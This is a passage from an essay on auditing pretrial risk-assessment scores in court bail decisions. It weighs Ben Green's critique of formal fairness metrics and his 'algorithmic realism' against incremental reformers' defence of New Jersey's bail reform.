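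A court could instead test a score in stages and stop if it fails one. It would first use old local records to check whether the score predicts well for each group, which is inexpensive and poses no risk to defendants. Judges could then decide practice cases with and without the score, including some with errors deliberately added to the data. Green and Chen's second experiment suggests that this stage could also settle practical questions, such as whether judges should make their own estimate first. Practice cases lack the pressure of a real hearing, so good results would justify a pilot but not full adoption.

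Next, staff could calculate scores for real cases without showing them to judges. That would test the data collection and record how judges decide unaided. The court would show judges the scores only after this stage, and then in randomly chosen cases. Green's 2020 paper suggests another safeguard, "sunset provisions", under which a court could keep using an algorithm only if it was approved again after an assessment of its effects.

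The main weakness of this plan is sample size. Suppose a court detains about 30 percent of defendants and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point change in the racial gap. By a standard calculation, it would need about 29,000 cases, even if they were split equally between two racial groups and between hearings with and without the score. Most counties would have to pool their data, but the trials in Wisconsin and Utah suggest that the same tool can have different effects in different courts. A small county could rule out a large harm, but it could not show that the score had no effect on racial fairness.

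### The objection that audits are too narrow

Green argues that a court could pass every part of such an audit and still be unjust. He imagines a score that predicts perfectly who will commit another crime, using data free of bias in policing. It would be calibrated and make no errors for any group, so the conflict in the COMPAS dispute would disappear. Yet it would label more Black defendants high-risk, because segregation, underfunded schools and other discrimination have exposed Black Americans to conditions that increase crime. If 40 percent of one group and 28 percent of another would reoffend, judges who followed the score would detain them at those rates. Under Jung and colleagues' standard, the gap would be justified because it reflects real differences in risk. Green objects that detaining people at these rates would punish them for disadvantages society had imposed on them.

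Green uses this argument to reinterpret the mathematics of fairness. Calibration means treating people with the same risk alike, which he calls formal equality. He associates equal error rates with substantive equality, the goal of similar outcomes across groups. On this reading, the theorem shows that formal equality produces unequal outcomes in an unequal society. But the perfect score in his example is calibrated and has equal error rates, and the outcomes are still unequal, so neither measure is enough to produce the equality he wants.

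Green also objects that scores present risk as a trait of individuals. This makes jailing high-risk people seem like the natural response, even though better housing, health care and employment might reduce risk for everyone. A careful, seemingly neutral procedure can also make detention before trial look more legitimate. The Supreme Court upheld preventive detention only in 1987, in *United States v. Salerno*, and Green argues that reforms based on risk scores have since made it look modern.

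New Jersey gives this argument some support. According to New Jersey Courts, the state's reform included both a risk-based system and a constitutional amendment allowing the detention of defendants who pose a substantial risk of flight or danger. But Green's evidence that scores themselves make detention more acceptable is largely analogies, such as one to diversity training that creates an appearance of fairness without reducing bias. Illinois narrowed preventive detention when it abolished money bail, so bail reform does not have to expand detention.

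Green's book *Algorithmic Realism*, published in October 2026, turns this critique into a method. *Pour un réalisme algorithmique* (Guillaud, 2026) describes the book as a manual for people who work with data. The book rejects "algorithmic formalism", which evaluates an algorithm by its mathematical properties, and proposes judging it by "the impacts it generates in practice" (Green, 2026, *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism*). The method covers a project from choosing a problem to retiring the tool. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (Hendrix, 2026), Green explains that algorithms with good accuracy and fairness figures can fail because the people meant to use them misunderstand the information or don't want it.

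The choice of problem can matter more than the algorithm. Green was working with Boston's emergency services to shorten response times, and the obvious project was to station ambulances more efficiently. The data showed that many calls came from people who needed social services rather than urgent medical care, so he and the emergency services proposed a separate team for those calls, which freed ambulances for emergencies. A court that took the same approach to missed hearings might find that defendants forget the date or have no transport, and pay for reminders and rides before considering a better score.

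The book is also more hopeful than the 2020 paper, which called risk assessments an "ill-advised tool" for challenging incarceration. Green is now optimistic about technology again, though more cautiously, and thinks data scientists can contribute to social change if they stop expecting technical solutions to entrenched problems.

People who favor incremental reform reply that judges will keep making bail decisions while society works on housing and schools, and that a better procedure can help the people in jail now. Arnold Ventures, which funded the PSA, quotes the New Jersey public defender Joseph Krakora on why defenders supported the state's reform. Defenders wanted to free people charged with minor offenses who were in jail "because they were poor", while law enforcement wanted to be able to detain high-risk defendants without bail. The two sides did not have to agree on the causes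 of crime. Chief Justice Stuart Rabner said the reform had generally "worked as intended" (New Jersey Courts, 2023). The committee reviewing it recommended further research on whether the PSA could predict more accurately and help reduce racial disparities.

Money bail has nearly disappeared in New Jersey, which is a substantial benefit, and the incremental reformers are right that defendants can't wait for deeper changes. But this change and the fall in the state's jail population are both weak evidence for the risk score itself. The racial disparity in the state's jails has also persisted, as Green's argument would lead us to expect. Green denies that states must choose between risk scores and the status quo, since they can reduce detention directly or respond to high risk with support.

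Incremental reformers and Green could use the same audit, and Green's proposal for sunset provisions depends on one. They would disagree about what to do if the audit found no fault at any stage, yet one group was still detained at a much higher rate. Incremental reformers would keep the score and try to improve its accuracy, while Green would want the court to detain fewer people and the government to address the conditions that put people at risk.
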